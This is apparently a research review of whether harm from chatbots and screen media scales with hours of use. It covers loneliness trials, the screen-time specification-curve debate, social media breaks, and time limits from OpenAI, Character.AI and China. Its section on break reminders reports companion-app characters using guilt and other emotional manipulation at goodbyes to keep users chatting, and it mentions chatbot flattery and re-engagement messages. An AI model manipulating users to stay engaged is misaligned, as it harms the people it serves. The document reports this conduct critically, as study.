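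These results are good evidence that what a chatbot says matters, because everyone talked for the same length of time. De Freitas and colleagues are careful about how long the benefit lasts, claiming reductions in momentary loneliness "at least at the time scales of a day and a week" (quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review).

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Each day, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, others chatted with a supportive AI friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and chatting with the AI worked no better than writing in the journal.

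UBC News reports that the students were in a less negative mood after chatting with the chatbot than after writing in the journal, and that the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But they were less likely to keep chatting with it after the study than the paired students were to keep texting each other. If a study measures only how people feel straight after a conversation, researchers may mistake a better mood for reduced loneliness.

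Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. This is some evidence that a short daily chat isn't very harmful. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a fairly large effect of around 0.4 SD, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The Canadian trial had about 100 students in each group, so it could also have missed a small benefit or harm.

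### Asking people to talk more

In a much larger trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) tested the claim that AI can treat loneliness. They asked half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the others, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that they found the conversations pleasant.

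In their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), Fréget and colleagues gave reasons to expect either result. Daily conversations might help people sort out their feelings and make them more willing to see others, or might lead them to dwell on their problems and use AI as a substitute for company. Because the researchers had committed to both possibilities and a list of outcomes in advance, they had little room to choose an explanation to fit the data.

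The trial is strong evidence about the direction of the effect, but it was so large that a statistically significant effect may be too small to be important. Fréget and colleagues planned for 10,000 participants so that they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 SD, which could hardly matter to most people even if it were real.

The comparison group also had no daily task. The people who talked to AI spent a month examining their experiences, feelings and worries, which might make anyone more aware of being lonely, with or without an AI. A group that kept a diary about the same subjects would have tested this. The Canadian trial did include a journal, and the chatbot did no worse than the journal. But keeping a diary would not obviously lead people to eat alone more often, so the extra solitary dinners suggest displacement.

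The trial also did not isolate the effect of the amount of use, because participants increased their use of AI specifically for personal conversations. As in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the subject of the conversations may have mattered as well as their number.

### Taking AI away

Many earlier experiments looked at what happens when people start using AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* looked at what happens when they stop. Its lead author, Dora Zhao, is quoted in Dolan (2026), *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, as explaining that assistants were already common, so the team wanted to study sustained use.

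The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations. The researchers randomly assigned people to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. They gave everyone a browser extension that blocked 36 AI websites and checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

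Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the two-week group would be less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person, by 0.18 SD, and felt better supported. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working did not clearly change.

Afterwards, 18.8% of the two-week group's written comments described seeking more interaction with other people, and 7.7% mentioned asking people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some participants had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. About 9% of comments mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. So AI seems to have displaced company partly by answering questions and partly by taking up time. However, 42.3% of comments described little or no change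 in social life.

One weakness of this trial is that participants knew which group they were in. Those who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly. The one-day break was meant to make the purpose harder to guess, but can't have hidden it completely. But the gap in socialising widened over the two weeks, which fits a gradual change of habit better than a wish to please the researchers.

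Dropout is a bigger worry. About 26% of the one-day group failed to finish, compared with 14% of the two-week group, perhaps because the one-day group's bonus for staying off AI was only $5.71, while the two-week group's was $80. If the people who left the one-day group mostly had busy social lives, those who remained would be lonelier, and the two-week break would look better than it was. The researchers got similar estimates when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to leave, but this correction works only if the characteristics they measured explain who left.

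The most interesting result for the exposure-based model is that people who had used ChatGPT for longer each day gained no more from the break than lighter users did, though people who had held an account for longer did gain more. We would expect this if habits such as asking ChatGPT instead of a colleague build up over months and take little time. But the study didn't randomise account age, and early adopters may differ in other ways, such as being more likely to work from home.

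Two weeks after people could use AI again, the two-week group was still 0.16 SD less lonely than the other group. Its members also reported using AI less, but the groups did not clearly differ in the usage records. Only about half of the original participants shared these records, so the data could have missed a modest difference. If use did not differ, people may have kept up the social habits they had revived, or may simply have believed that they were using AI less. Studies that rely on self-reported use should probably treat it with caution.

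The French and American trials make it likely that AI use causes some loneliness on average. People who added conversations became lonelier, and people who stopped became less lonely, which neither self-selection nor a third factor can easily explain. But the American effect is small. Where surveys find a much larger gap in loneliness between heavy and light users, most of it is probably due to who chooses to use chatbots heavily.

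The value of a break also depends on what people give up. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write job applications may not think a 0.10 SD reduction in loneliness is worth two weeks without it. The researchers don't recommend giving up AI, and suggest designing assistants that help people work and talk together.

### A trial that would vary the hours

These trials compared more use with usual use, or a long break with a short one. None compared several amounts of the same use. Regulators would need that comparison to choose between a 30-minute limit and a two-hour limit.

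A suitable trial could recruit adults who already spend about two hours a day with a companion chatbot. Software on their phones would randomly assign each person no limit, a daily limit of one hour or 20 minutes, or no access. Everyone would keep the same chatbot, so any difference between the groups would come from the amount of use. Nobody would have to use it more than they already did. The researchers would exclude people in crisis and make any reduction in access gradual.

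A fifth group would keep using the chatbot but give up an hour a day of online video. If they became as sociable as the people who gave up an hour with the chatbot, the benefit would come from having a free hour, not from avoiding chatbots in particular.

Detecting a difference of 0.10 SD between two groups, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 1,570 people in each. Five groups would need 7,850 people. Recruiting about 9,800 would allow for a fifth dropping out, and is still fewer than the French trial recruited. Paying every group the same would reduce the uneven dropout that affected the American trial, and recording use automatically would avoid relying on people's memories.

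The researchers would measure loneliness, sleep and in-person contact before the limits began and every week for six months. They could then see whether in-person contact rose before loneliness fell, which the Character.AI study could not show. They could also estimate how the effects vary with the amount of use. If going from two hours to one helped but going from one hour to 20 minutes made no further difference, there would probably be a threshold between one hour and two.

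## What the screen-time dispute teaches

The best-studied exposure-based model of harm from media concerns screen time. According to the displacement hypothesis, which dates from at least 1988, harm is directly proportional to hours of use, because each hour at a screen replaces something better, such as seeing friends, reading or exercise. *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2017) describes this as the predominant view in the research it reviewed. Researchers have tested the hypothesis on surveys of hundreds of thousands of teenagers, but still disagree about whether the harm is large enough to matter and, often, about how to summarise the same data.

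### Running every defensible analysis

The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published an influential study of this question in 2019. Orben's *Improving Transparency*, a thesis chapter that presents the same analysis, explains why earlier studies had reached conflicting results. Teenagers answer dozens of questions about their feelings and habits in large surveys, and researchers must choose which answers count as "well-being" and which as "technology use". Each choice may be reasonable, but a researcher who tries several and publishes the most striking result can mislead people without inventing any data.

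Specification-curve analysis is meant to solve this problem. Researchers list the defensible options for each analytic decision, run every combination (or a large sample of them), and order the results from most negative to most positive. Readers can then see whether a published result was typical or extreme.

Orben and Przybylski applied this method to two American surveys and one British one, covering 355,358 adolescents. In the British survey, teenagers answered 24 questions about how they felt, and their caregivers answered 25 about the teenagers' behaviour and difficulties. Averaging any combination of questions within either set gives about 50 million measures of well-being. With six measures of technology use, and the choice of whether to adjust for things like household income, there were 603,979,752 possible analyses. The researchers ran 20,004 of them. For the American surveys,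 there were 372 and 40,966 possible analyses.

In the median analysis, a teenager who used technology 1 SD more than average had well-being 0.035 SD lower in one American survey, 0.005 SD lower in the other and 0.032 SD lower in the British one. Technology use typically explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being between teenagers. Orben concludes that effects this small probably don't justify a change in policy.

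The 0.4% is the highest of the three surveys' medians, and many individual analyses gave higher figures. For social media alone, the median in the British survey was 0.9%.

The study became famous for a comparison with potatoes. In one of the American surveys, eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being as technology use did. In the British survey, wearing glasses had a more negative association than technology use, and binge drinking had an about equally negative one. A headline could make screens sound harmless or dangerous depending on which comparison it used. None of these comparisons shows what causes what.

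### What an average can hide

Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020) replied to the study in *Underestimating digital media harm*. Another commentary, *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* by Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020), criticised a companion study in which Orben and Przybylski had used time diaries. Its main criticism was that they had averaged together things that should be kept apart. Television and phone calls may do little harm, so combining them with social media makes any harm from social media look smaller. Combining boys and girls likewise understates the harm to girls if girls are harmed more. A linear correlation can also miss harm that appears only among heavy users.

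The British survey shows how much a result can depend on how the data are summarized. The 0.4% figure comes from this survey, but Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, use the same survey to report that girls who spent more than five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as girls who spent less than one. Both figures can be right, because the first covers all teenagers, many kinds of technology and many measures of well-being, while the second compares only the heaviest and lightest users, for the sex, activity and outcome that worry Haidt and Rausch most.

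They also cite a re-analysis of all three surveys that looked at girls and social media separately. It found median associations of −0.11 to −0.24, which correspond to roughly 1% to 6% of the variation. Przybylski has faced the same complaint about later work. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) reply that critics who accuse them of "blending" have misunderstood their methods.

Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, raise a more basic statistical objection, which is that the median of two opposite associations can be near zero even when neither is small. In the British data, teenagers who used social media for at least seven hours a day had 2.72 times the odds of reporting depressive symptoms, compared with those who used none. But parents reported fewer difficulties among heavy users, with an odds ratio of 0.49.

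Specification curve analysis can also exaggerate harm. Semken and Rossell simulated a treatment that had no effect but was correlated with a confounder that did. Estimates were correctly about 0 when the analysis adjusted for the confounder and about 1 when it didn't. The specification curve weighted both kinds of analysis equally, so its median was 0.5, and it wrongly indicated an effect in every simulation. Running thousands of analyses guards against picking a convenient one, but it doesn't remove the bias from those that omit a confounder.

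In the British survey, the median association was −0.068 without adjustments and −0.005 with them, so the choice of adjustments determines whether much of an association remains. One of the adjustments was for parents' distress. If distressed parents have unhappier children who also spend more time on screens, researchers need to adjust for it. But if a child's heavy screen use upsets the parents, and this makes the child unhappy, adjusting removes part of the harm researchers are trying to measure. Twenge and colleagues object to the adjustments for this second reason. Parry (2024) warns against adjusting for too little, using simulations to show that models that leave out confounders can give biased conclusions.

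The two sides also disagree about studies that follow teenagers over time. Odgers (2024) argues that when these studies link social media use to mental-health problems, it is because young people who already have such problems use social media more, or use it differently. Haidt and Rausch accept that this sometimes happens, but say that most of the better recent studies also find that heavy use predicts later depression.

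### When 0.4% is trivial and when it matters

If screen time explains exactly 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being, the correlation is about −0.063, because 0.063 squared is about 0.004. Two very different situations could produce this same figure.

In the first case, every hour has the same tiny effect on everyone. Well-being has an SD of 10 points and daily screen time has an SD of two hours. Teenagers score 0.63 points lower on average for every extra two hours a day they spend on screens, or about 0.3 points per hour. Even if screens cause the whole difference, persuading every teenager to give up an hour a day would raise average well-being by only 0.03 SD, a gain few parents would think worth arguing over every day.

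In the second case, the harm falls on a few people. Out of a million teenagers, 100,000 are heavy users, and 10% of them are depressed, compared with 5% of everyone else. Heavy users have twice the risk, but heavy use explains only about 0.4% of the variation in who is depressed, because most heavy users are not depressed and most depressed teenagers are not heavy users. If heavy use causes the difference, it accounts for 5,000 cases of depression, which would matter a great deal.

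A government can't tell which situation it is in from the percentage alone. It would also need to know the absolute risk at each level of use and how much of the difference in risk the use causes. If heavy users were already more likely to become depressed for other reasons, the number of preventable cases could be anywhere from zero to 5,000.

### People don't know how long they spend

Most of this research relies on people's own estimates of their use. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined studies that had both estimates and automatic records from phones or other devices. The correlation between the two was only 0.38. The average estimate was within 5% of the recorded average in just 3 of 49 comparisons. Overestimates and underestimates were equally common.

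If the errors are random, the surveys probably understate any harm. Suppose the device records are exactly right and people's errors are unrelated to their well-being. Then the true correlation is the measured one divided by 0.38, so 0.063 becomes about 0.17, and technology use explains 2.8% of the variation in well-being instead of 0.4%.

But the errors may not be random. Unhappy people may feel that they are always on their phones and so overestimate their use. That would produce a link between reported use and unhappiness even if actual use made no difference. Parry and colleagues cite a study in which the size of people's errors was related to their well-being. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, a newer comparison of 495 American adolescents, found that anxiety and similar symptoms correlated with teenagers' estimates of their social media use over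 the past year, but not with the use their phones recorded. The correlation was so weak (0.05) that the difference may be due to chance. Still, *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* notes that studies using device records typically find little or no link between screen time and well-being.

Parry and colleagues also compared device records with questionnaires about problematic use, and the correlation was lower still, at 0.25. This is some of the clearest evidence from outside AI research that heavy use and dependence are different things. Researchers should use device records to measure how long people use something and a separate measure to find out whether they can stop.

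### Moderate use and individual differences

Przybylski and Weinstein proposed an alternative to the displacement hypothesis. In their "Goldilocks" hypothesis, moderate use does no harm and may help, because teenagers with too little access miss out on their friends' social lives, while those with too much lose time for other things. This is the inverted U described earlier. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance and tested the hypothesis on 120,115 English 15-year-olds.

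As most kinds of screen use increased, well-being rose and then fell. The turning point on weekdays was 1 hour 40 minutes for video games, 1 hour 57 minutes for smartphones, 3 hours 41 minutes for films and television, and 4 hours 17 minutes for computers. At weekends, the turning points ranged from 3 hours 35 minutes to 4 hours 50 minutes. Beyond these points, more use was associated with lower well-being, but it explained at most 1% of the variation in well-being. Regular sleep and breakfast each had an association with well-being at least three times as large.

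The gap between weekdays and weekends supports a limited version of the displacement hypothesis. Two hours of video games is past the turning point on a school day but well short of it on a Saturday, when there is more time for other activities. If the harm depended only on the number of hours, the turning point would be the same on both days.

These turning points are not safe limits, though, because the survey questioned people only once and self-selection could produce the curve. A 15-year-old who never uses a smartphone may have few friends to message, and would probably not become happier by using one for two hours. Przybylski and Weinstein adjusted for gender, ethnicity and the deprivation of the local area, but not for friendships. They also gave up adding the four activities together, because a fifth of the teenagers reported more than 12 hours on a weekday. Many were using several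 screens at once, so even "total screen time" has no obvious meaning.

Averages can also hide opposite reactions. Beyens and colleagues collected 2,155 reports from adolescents over one week and estimated how each person's mood varied with their social media use. As summarised in *Dynamics of adolescents' smartphone use and well-being are positive but ephemeral*, 46% felt better after passive use (such as browsing other people's posts), 44% felt no different, and 10% felt worse.

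If those figures hold more widely, a limit for everyone would take something pleasant from almost half of teenagers to help a tenth. But feeling better for an hour doesn't mean a teenager will be better off after a year. A week of reports per person is also so little data that some of the 10% might, by chance, have been in the 46% a week later.

### Taking social media away

Experiments can avoid the arguments about confounders. Semken and Rossell cite work by Allcott and colleagues (2020) as experimental evidence that social media lowers mental well-being. In many similar trials since then, researchers have asked a randomly chosen group to cut down or stop using social media, and reviewers have pooled the results in meta-analyses.

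Reviewers disagree about whether cutting down on social media improves mental health. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088 SD, with a confidence interval of −0.018 to 0.197. He concluded that the experiments undermine the claim that less social media would improve adolescents' mental health. Haidt and Rausch prefer a meta-analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants, which found benefits of 0.19 SD for depression, 0.28 SD for anxiety and 0.22 SD for well-being.

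These estimates differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Ferguson's interval includes a benefit of 0.19 SD, so the 27 studies are weak evidence that cutting down doesn't help, though a benefit of that size would be small.

The length of the break may explain some of the disagreement. According to Haidt and Rausch, a re-analysis of Ferguson's data found that breaks of under a week made people feel worse, by 0.175 SD, while longer ones made them feel better, by 0.156 SD. They suggest that people go through something like withdrawal first. This is plausible, but the re-analysts divided the studies after the results were known, and Haidt and Rausch describe their own chapter as the case for the prosecution. A trial that randomly assigned people to breaks of different lengths would be more convincing.

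As in the trial that took ChatGPT away, participants' expectations may bias their answers, since many have probably heard that social media is bad for them. Haidt and Rausch report that Meta's own researchers ran such a trial in 2020, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. Meta dismissed the results as "tainted" by media coverage of the company. It had an obvious interest in dismissing them, but the objection applies to nearly every trial of this kind.

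### Addictive use and total time

Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, asked whether addictive use matters more than hours of screen use. They analysed data on 4,285 American children, who were about ten at the start. In three later annual surveys, the children answered questions about addictive use of social media, phones and video games. The researchers grouped them by how their scores changed.

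For nearly a third of the children, scores for social media or phones rose from about the age of 11. Compared with children whose social media scores stayed low, those whose scores were rising had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour, and those whose scores reached a high peak had 2.39 times the risk. Total screen time at the start of the study was not associated with any of the outcomes.

This fits the distinction between dependence and heavy use, but the comparison was not fair, because the researchers measured total time when the children were about ten and addictive use two to four years later. A ten-year-old may spend most of those hours on cartoons and games, which may be a poor guide to how the same child will use Instagram at 13. A fair comparison would require measuring total time and addictive use at the same ages.

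It is also uncertain whether addictive use causes the harm, because a child who is already in distress may turn to a phone for relief and find it hard to put down. Even if addictive use does cause harm, the study doesn't show what to do about it. Psychiatrist J. John Mann, a co-author, told Columbia University Irving Medical Center that nobody knows whether such children need to give up screens completely or just use them less. He added that in other addictions, partial access can quickly reinforce the problem. If that is true of screens, an hour a day could be a sensible limit for most children but a bad one for those at greatest risk.

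### How paediatricians moved away from hours

The American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents children's doctors in the United States, was for years the best-known source of advice to limit screen time. In *New AAP 'Screen Time' Recommendations Focus Less on Screens* (Coffey, 2026), the paediatrician Libby Milkovich says that the academy based its 2016 limits on television research, and that applying this research to today's devices is much more complex. A television programme is the same for every child who watches it, but an hour on a tablet could be spent on a video call with a grandparent or on gambling-like games.

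In January 2026 the American Academy of Pediatrics published its first new guidance in ten years. *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents* (Munzer, Parga-Belinkie and Milkovich, 2026) argues that "screen limits alone" are not enough to understand children's media use. The accompanying technical report (2026) calls screen time "just the tip of the iceberg" and includes artificial intelligence and interactive agents among the technologies that children now encounter. The academy also puts much of the responsibility on companies, because most platforms are designed to increase engagement and profit rather than to support children's development (American Academy of Pediatrics, 2026).

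Mount Sinai's *Meet the Digital Ecosystem* (2026) recommends that doctors ask families about five things, the "5 Cs": child, content, calm, crowding out and communication. "Content" is the concern of the content-based model. "Crowding out" is another name for displacement, so the academy still holds that time matters. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) summarises the academy's view that designs meant to hold children's attention can displace sleep, exercise and time with other people. A doctor should now ask what the hours replaced as well as how many there were. "Child" allows that the same app may affect an anxious child differently from a confident one.

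This is a professional judgement about how to advise families, not a finding that limits on hours fail. It is also harder to follow than a time limit, because a parent can check whether a child has had two hours but may struggle to judge whether an app is crowding out something more valuable.

### From feeds to chatbots

Researchers studying chatbots could easily repeat these mistakes. A single measure of "AI use" combines tax questions with romantic role-play, much as older surveys combined television with social media. If practical use were associated with slightly higher well-being and companionship with slightly lower well-being, the two might cancel out and the survey would show no association. Researchers can avoid this by reporting results separately for each kind of use, and by giving the absolute risk for heavy users as well as a correlation across the whole sample. They can also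 measure use more accurately than most screen-time researchers did, because chatbot companies hold exact records of when people talked and for how long.

The size of the effects doesn't transfer to chatbots, however, because a social media feed selects posts that other people have made, while a chatbot composes its replies for one person. A teenager who opens a feed after a row with a friend might see a funny video that a million others have watched. A chatbot will discuss the row itself and, if it has memory, may bring it up again the next week. That could make its help more useful and its bad advice more persuasive, but research on feeds can't show by how much.

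Many of the harms that Haidt and Rausch attribute to social media, including cyberbullying and sexual extortion, come from other users. Someone who talks only to a chatbot doesn't face these harms or feel left out after seeing classmates' holiday photos. But chatbots have their own risks, such as flattery that adapts to what the user has just said.

Social media is also harder to give up alone. Haidt and Rausch describe a study in which American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When asked about a month in which most other students on campus gave up the apps too, they were on average willing to pay for it to happen. They used the apps partly because everyone else did, so trials in which a few individuals quit may miss much of the benefit of everyone quitting together. A companion chatbot works just as well if none of the user's friends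 have one, so trials with individuals should come closer to measuring its full effect.

Chatbots are easier to study than social media in one way, because a developer can change the manner of every reply, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth. A social media company can change which posts it shows but doesn't write them. However, seeing what each person received is harder with chatbots, because every conversation is different and reading them intrudes on privacy.

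The consequences of a wrong decision also differ. Haidt and Rausch say that governments should act if social media is probably harmful, without waiting for proof beyond reasonable doubt. They reason that a mistaken restriction would do little harm, since children would only have to wait until about 16 and could keep in touch in other ways. This argument is reasonable for a 13-year-old who wants TikTok, but much weaker for a housebound adult who has only a chatbot for company most afternoons.

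## Limits on time and whether they work

Companies can limit exposure gently, by showing people how long they have been chatting, or drastically, by shutting out a whole age group. The table lists seven safeguards, roughly from weakest to strongest. They affect different measures of exposure, so a safeguard that helps with lost sleep may not reduce constant checking.

| Safeguard | Measure of exposure it changes | Harm it could prevent |
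|---|---|---|
| Usage display | Total time, if the user or a parent acts on the figure | Use that creeps up unnoticed |
| Break reminder | Session length | Staying up later than intended |
| Notifications off | Number of sessions | Habitual checking |
| Session cap | Session length | Exhaustion, or a spiral of false beliefs within one long conversation |
| Daily cap | Total time per day | Displacement by heavy use |
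| Night curfew | Time of day | Lost sleep |
| Removal of an age group | Everything, including months of use | Any harm from the chatbot, at the price of any benefit |

Some of this order is debatable. Turning off notifications inconveniences users very little, because they can still open the app whenever they like, but it may prevent sessions they never planned. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Seewa AI, a small companion app whose developer built a system to email people who haven't replied for several days. A sample message reads "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

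A session cap does little if the user can start a new session straight away, especially when the chatbot remembers the last one. The cap needs a compulsory gap between sessions to have much effect. Even a generous cap could stop the most extreme use, though. "You shouldn't be able to have a 24-hour chat," the lawyer Sam Geisler told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

Some companies already cap use to make money. Seewa AI gives people ten free messages a day and sells subscriptions from $12.49 a month. A cap like this probably restricts casual users most, since the people most attached to a companion have the strongest reason to pay.

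### OpenAI's break reminders

OpenAI announced in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that from 4 August ChatGPT would show "gentle reminders" during long sessions. The example pop-up asks whether this is a good time for a break and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The announcement doesn't give the session length that triggers a reminder.

Break reminders appear when the user is already absorbed in the conversation, and one tap dismisses them. On a companion app, the character may also pressure the user to stay, in which case a reminder won't achieve much. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism cites research by Julian De Freitas on 1,200 goodbyes across six popular companion apps, in which 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt. In a follow-up study, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

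OpenAI also wrote that it cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, and that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits often do indicate usefulness, but in Milton and colleagues' survey of young adults, feeling dependent was much more strongly associated with frequent use than with long sessions. A company that shortens sessions while encouraging daily visits may be reducing the less important measure of exposure.

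### Character.AI's two-hour limit and ban

Character.AI tried several of these safeguards in turn. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes a reminder for all users after an hour of chat and a planned tool showing parents how long their children spent on the site and which characters they talked to most. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, now lists parental insights among the company's tools. These insights help only if parents look at them, and they don't cover what a child does on other apps.

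The company went much further on 29 October 2025, when it limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day, said it would lower that limit over the following weeks, and promised to end their open-ended chats by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users. The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". That concern fits the exposure-based model, although the company didn't say it had found such harm itself.

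The two stages affected heavy and light users very differently. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) mentions reports of teenagers using the site for up to seven hours a day. The first limit would have cut five hours from that, but it would not have affected a teenager who chatted for 20 minutes a day. The second stage would have removed those 20 minutes entirely.

In the final stage, the company removed the kind of interaction in which a character will talk about anything for as long as the user likes, but it didn't really limit time either. Under-18s kept features such as Stories. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* explains that they pick characters, a genre and a premise, then make choices as the plot unfolds. A teenager could still spend all evening on the site.

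### Where the teenagers went

There is little good evidence on how these teenagers fared. To find out whether they slept better or felt lonelier, researchers would have needed to question them before the ban as well as after it.

Reddit users disagree about age-based bans. *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat* quotes a self-described teenager who was angry about the ban but also happy, because "my addiction might be over finally". In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, one user had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access to it because of their age. Others accepted that younger users needed protection, but wanted sensible limits and a block on sexual material instead of a complete ban.

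The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for alternatives to Character.AI, and small developers eager to supply them. One developer launched a platform called HereHaven in January 2026 and put its core users at roughly 16 to 25. The developer said of people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." Many of the platforms the Bureau reviewed had no age check beyond a tickbox. On one of them, a popular character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". Some developers could also read users' private chats.

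A limit on one company can push people towards products with worse content, which is a serious drawback even if the limit is sensible. The investigation doesn't show how many teenagers moved. Seewa AI had fewer than 400 users when the Bureau spoke to its developer, while Character.AI's ban affected about two million people. If most of them stopped using such products and a few thousand moved to worse ones, the ban might still have done more good than harm.

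Others could have stayed by lying about their age. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, notes that Character.AI's users enter their own date of birth and can easily give a false one. The company promised a better system for checking ages, but stricter checks have drawbacks too. One user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues left a platform that asked to verify their face because they were afraid of being hacked or identified. An age check that some people evade can still reduce use, since many teenagers won't bother to lie, but those who do may well be the most dependent.

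An age limit also changes nothing for adults. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) raised this gap the day after Character.AI announced its limit.

### China's gaming limits

The largest test of compulsory time limits comes from video games. In November 2019 China required companies to stop people under 18 from playing online games for more than an hour and a half a day (three hours on public holidays), or at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

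*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) compared the 11 weeks before China's 2019 playtime rules with the 11 weeks after, using automatic records of about seven billion hours of play from 2.4 billion accounts. Heavy play, defined as more than four hours a day on six days of the week, rose from 0.77% of accounts to 0.88%, and the average account's playtime rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. After the stricter rules of 2021, heavy play rose again, from 0.44% to 0.59%.

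The rules probably didn't cause these increases. Heavy play rose by similar or larger amounts in many other countries after November 2019, and the researchers had decided in advance to treat any change smaller than a doubling of the odds as unimportant. But if the rules had sharply reduced heavy gaming across the country, the researchers should have seen a fall.

The study is much weaker evidence about teenagers, because its figures cover accounts of all ages. If minors held a tenth of the heavy accounts and the rules had halved the number of those minors' accounts, the overall rate would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.73%, and heavy play varied by more than that from week to week. The data also come from only one segment of the games industry.

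If the limits did fail, the most likely reason is evasion. Zendle and colleagues list several possible methods, including playing games that didn't follow the rules, using software to hide a player's location, and using an adult friend's or relative's account. They looked for a surge in new installations after the rules began, which might have meant that teenagers were opening extra accounts, but installations fell slightly. That check would not have detected teenagers using a parent's existing account.

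Time on chatbots may be even harder to limit than time on games. A game that a teenager's friends all play has few substitutes, but someone who wants to discuss a bad day can use any of dozens of chatbots. If each company enforces its own cap, a user with three apps gets three separate allowances.

### South Korea's night curfew

From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred people under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. The system disconnected them at midnight, according to *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan*, and the rule became known as the Cinderella law. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis that found no reduction in playtime, but the analysis relied on players' own reports, which are often inaccurate.

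Total playtime is also a poor test of a curfew. A 14-year-old who plays from nine to eleven instead of from eleven to one plays for as long but could get two more hours of sleep. To test a chatbot curfew, researchers should measure when people fall asleep as well as how long they chat. They should also check what people do after the cut-off, since a teenager who spends the hour after midnight watching videos instead gets no extra sleep.

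### Limits that people set for themselves

Voluntary limits have better evidence. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Everyone installed an Android app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the software blocked the app. Some people could override the block at once, others had to wait for up to 20 minutes, and the rest couldn't override it.

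Setting a limit was optional, but 89% of the people who had the feature set one. Over 12 weeks, the group spent an average of 22 minutes a day less on social media than people without the feature, a 16% reduction that didn't fade during that time. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks, which suggests that they valued the restriction.

A user who sets a limit decides the day before, when stopping is easy to agree to, while a user who gets a break reminder decides whether to stop at, say, 11 p.m. Deciding in advance is also the standard advice for Quinn's self-torturer.

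Simply adding the feature to a settings menu would probably achieve less. Allcott and colleagues guided participants through setting limits that matched how much they said they wanted to use each app, and they expect the effect would have been smaller without this help. Before the experiment, fewer than a quarter of participants had expressed interest in limiting their apps.

The benefits were also modest. People with the limit feature reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using their phones for longer than they meant to. But their overall well-being rose by only 0.04 SD, which could easily be chance. A company that reports only the minutes saved has not shown that its limits improve users' lives.

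In another part of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. They used it 56 minutes less per day while the payments lasted, and 12 minutes less per day six weeks after the payments ended. A temporary restriction may therefore weaken a habit, which is an argument for occasional breaks as well as permanent caps.

The results also show why one cap for everyone is crude. Allcott and colleagues estimate that, without self-control problems, participants would have used social media 48 minutes less a day on average. The reduction was under ten minutes for 22% of them and over 100 minutes for 13%. A compulsory cap takes time from people in the first group who are spending it as they want to. Self-chosen limits can avoid this, but someone who is dependent and doesn't want to stop may never set one.

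### Cutting someone off at a bad moment

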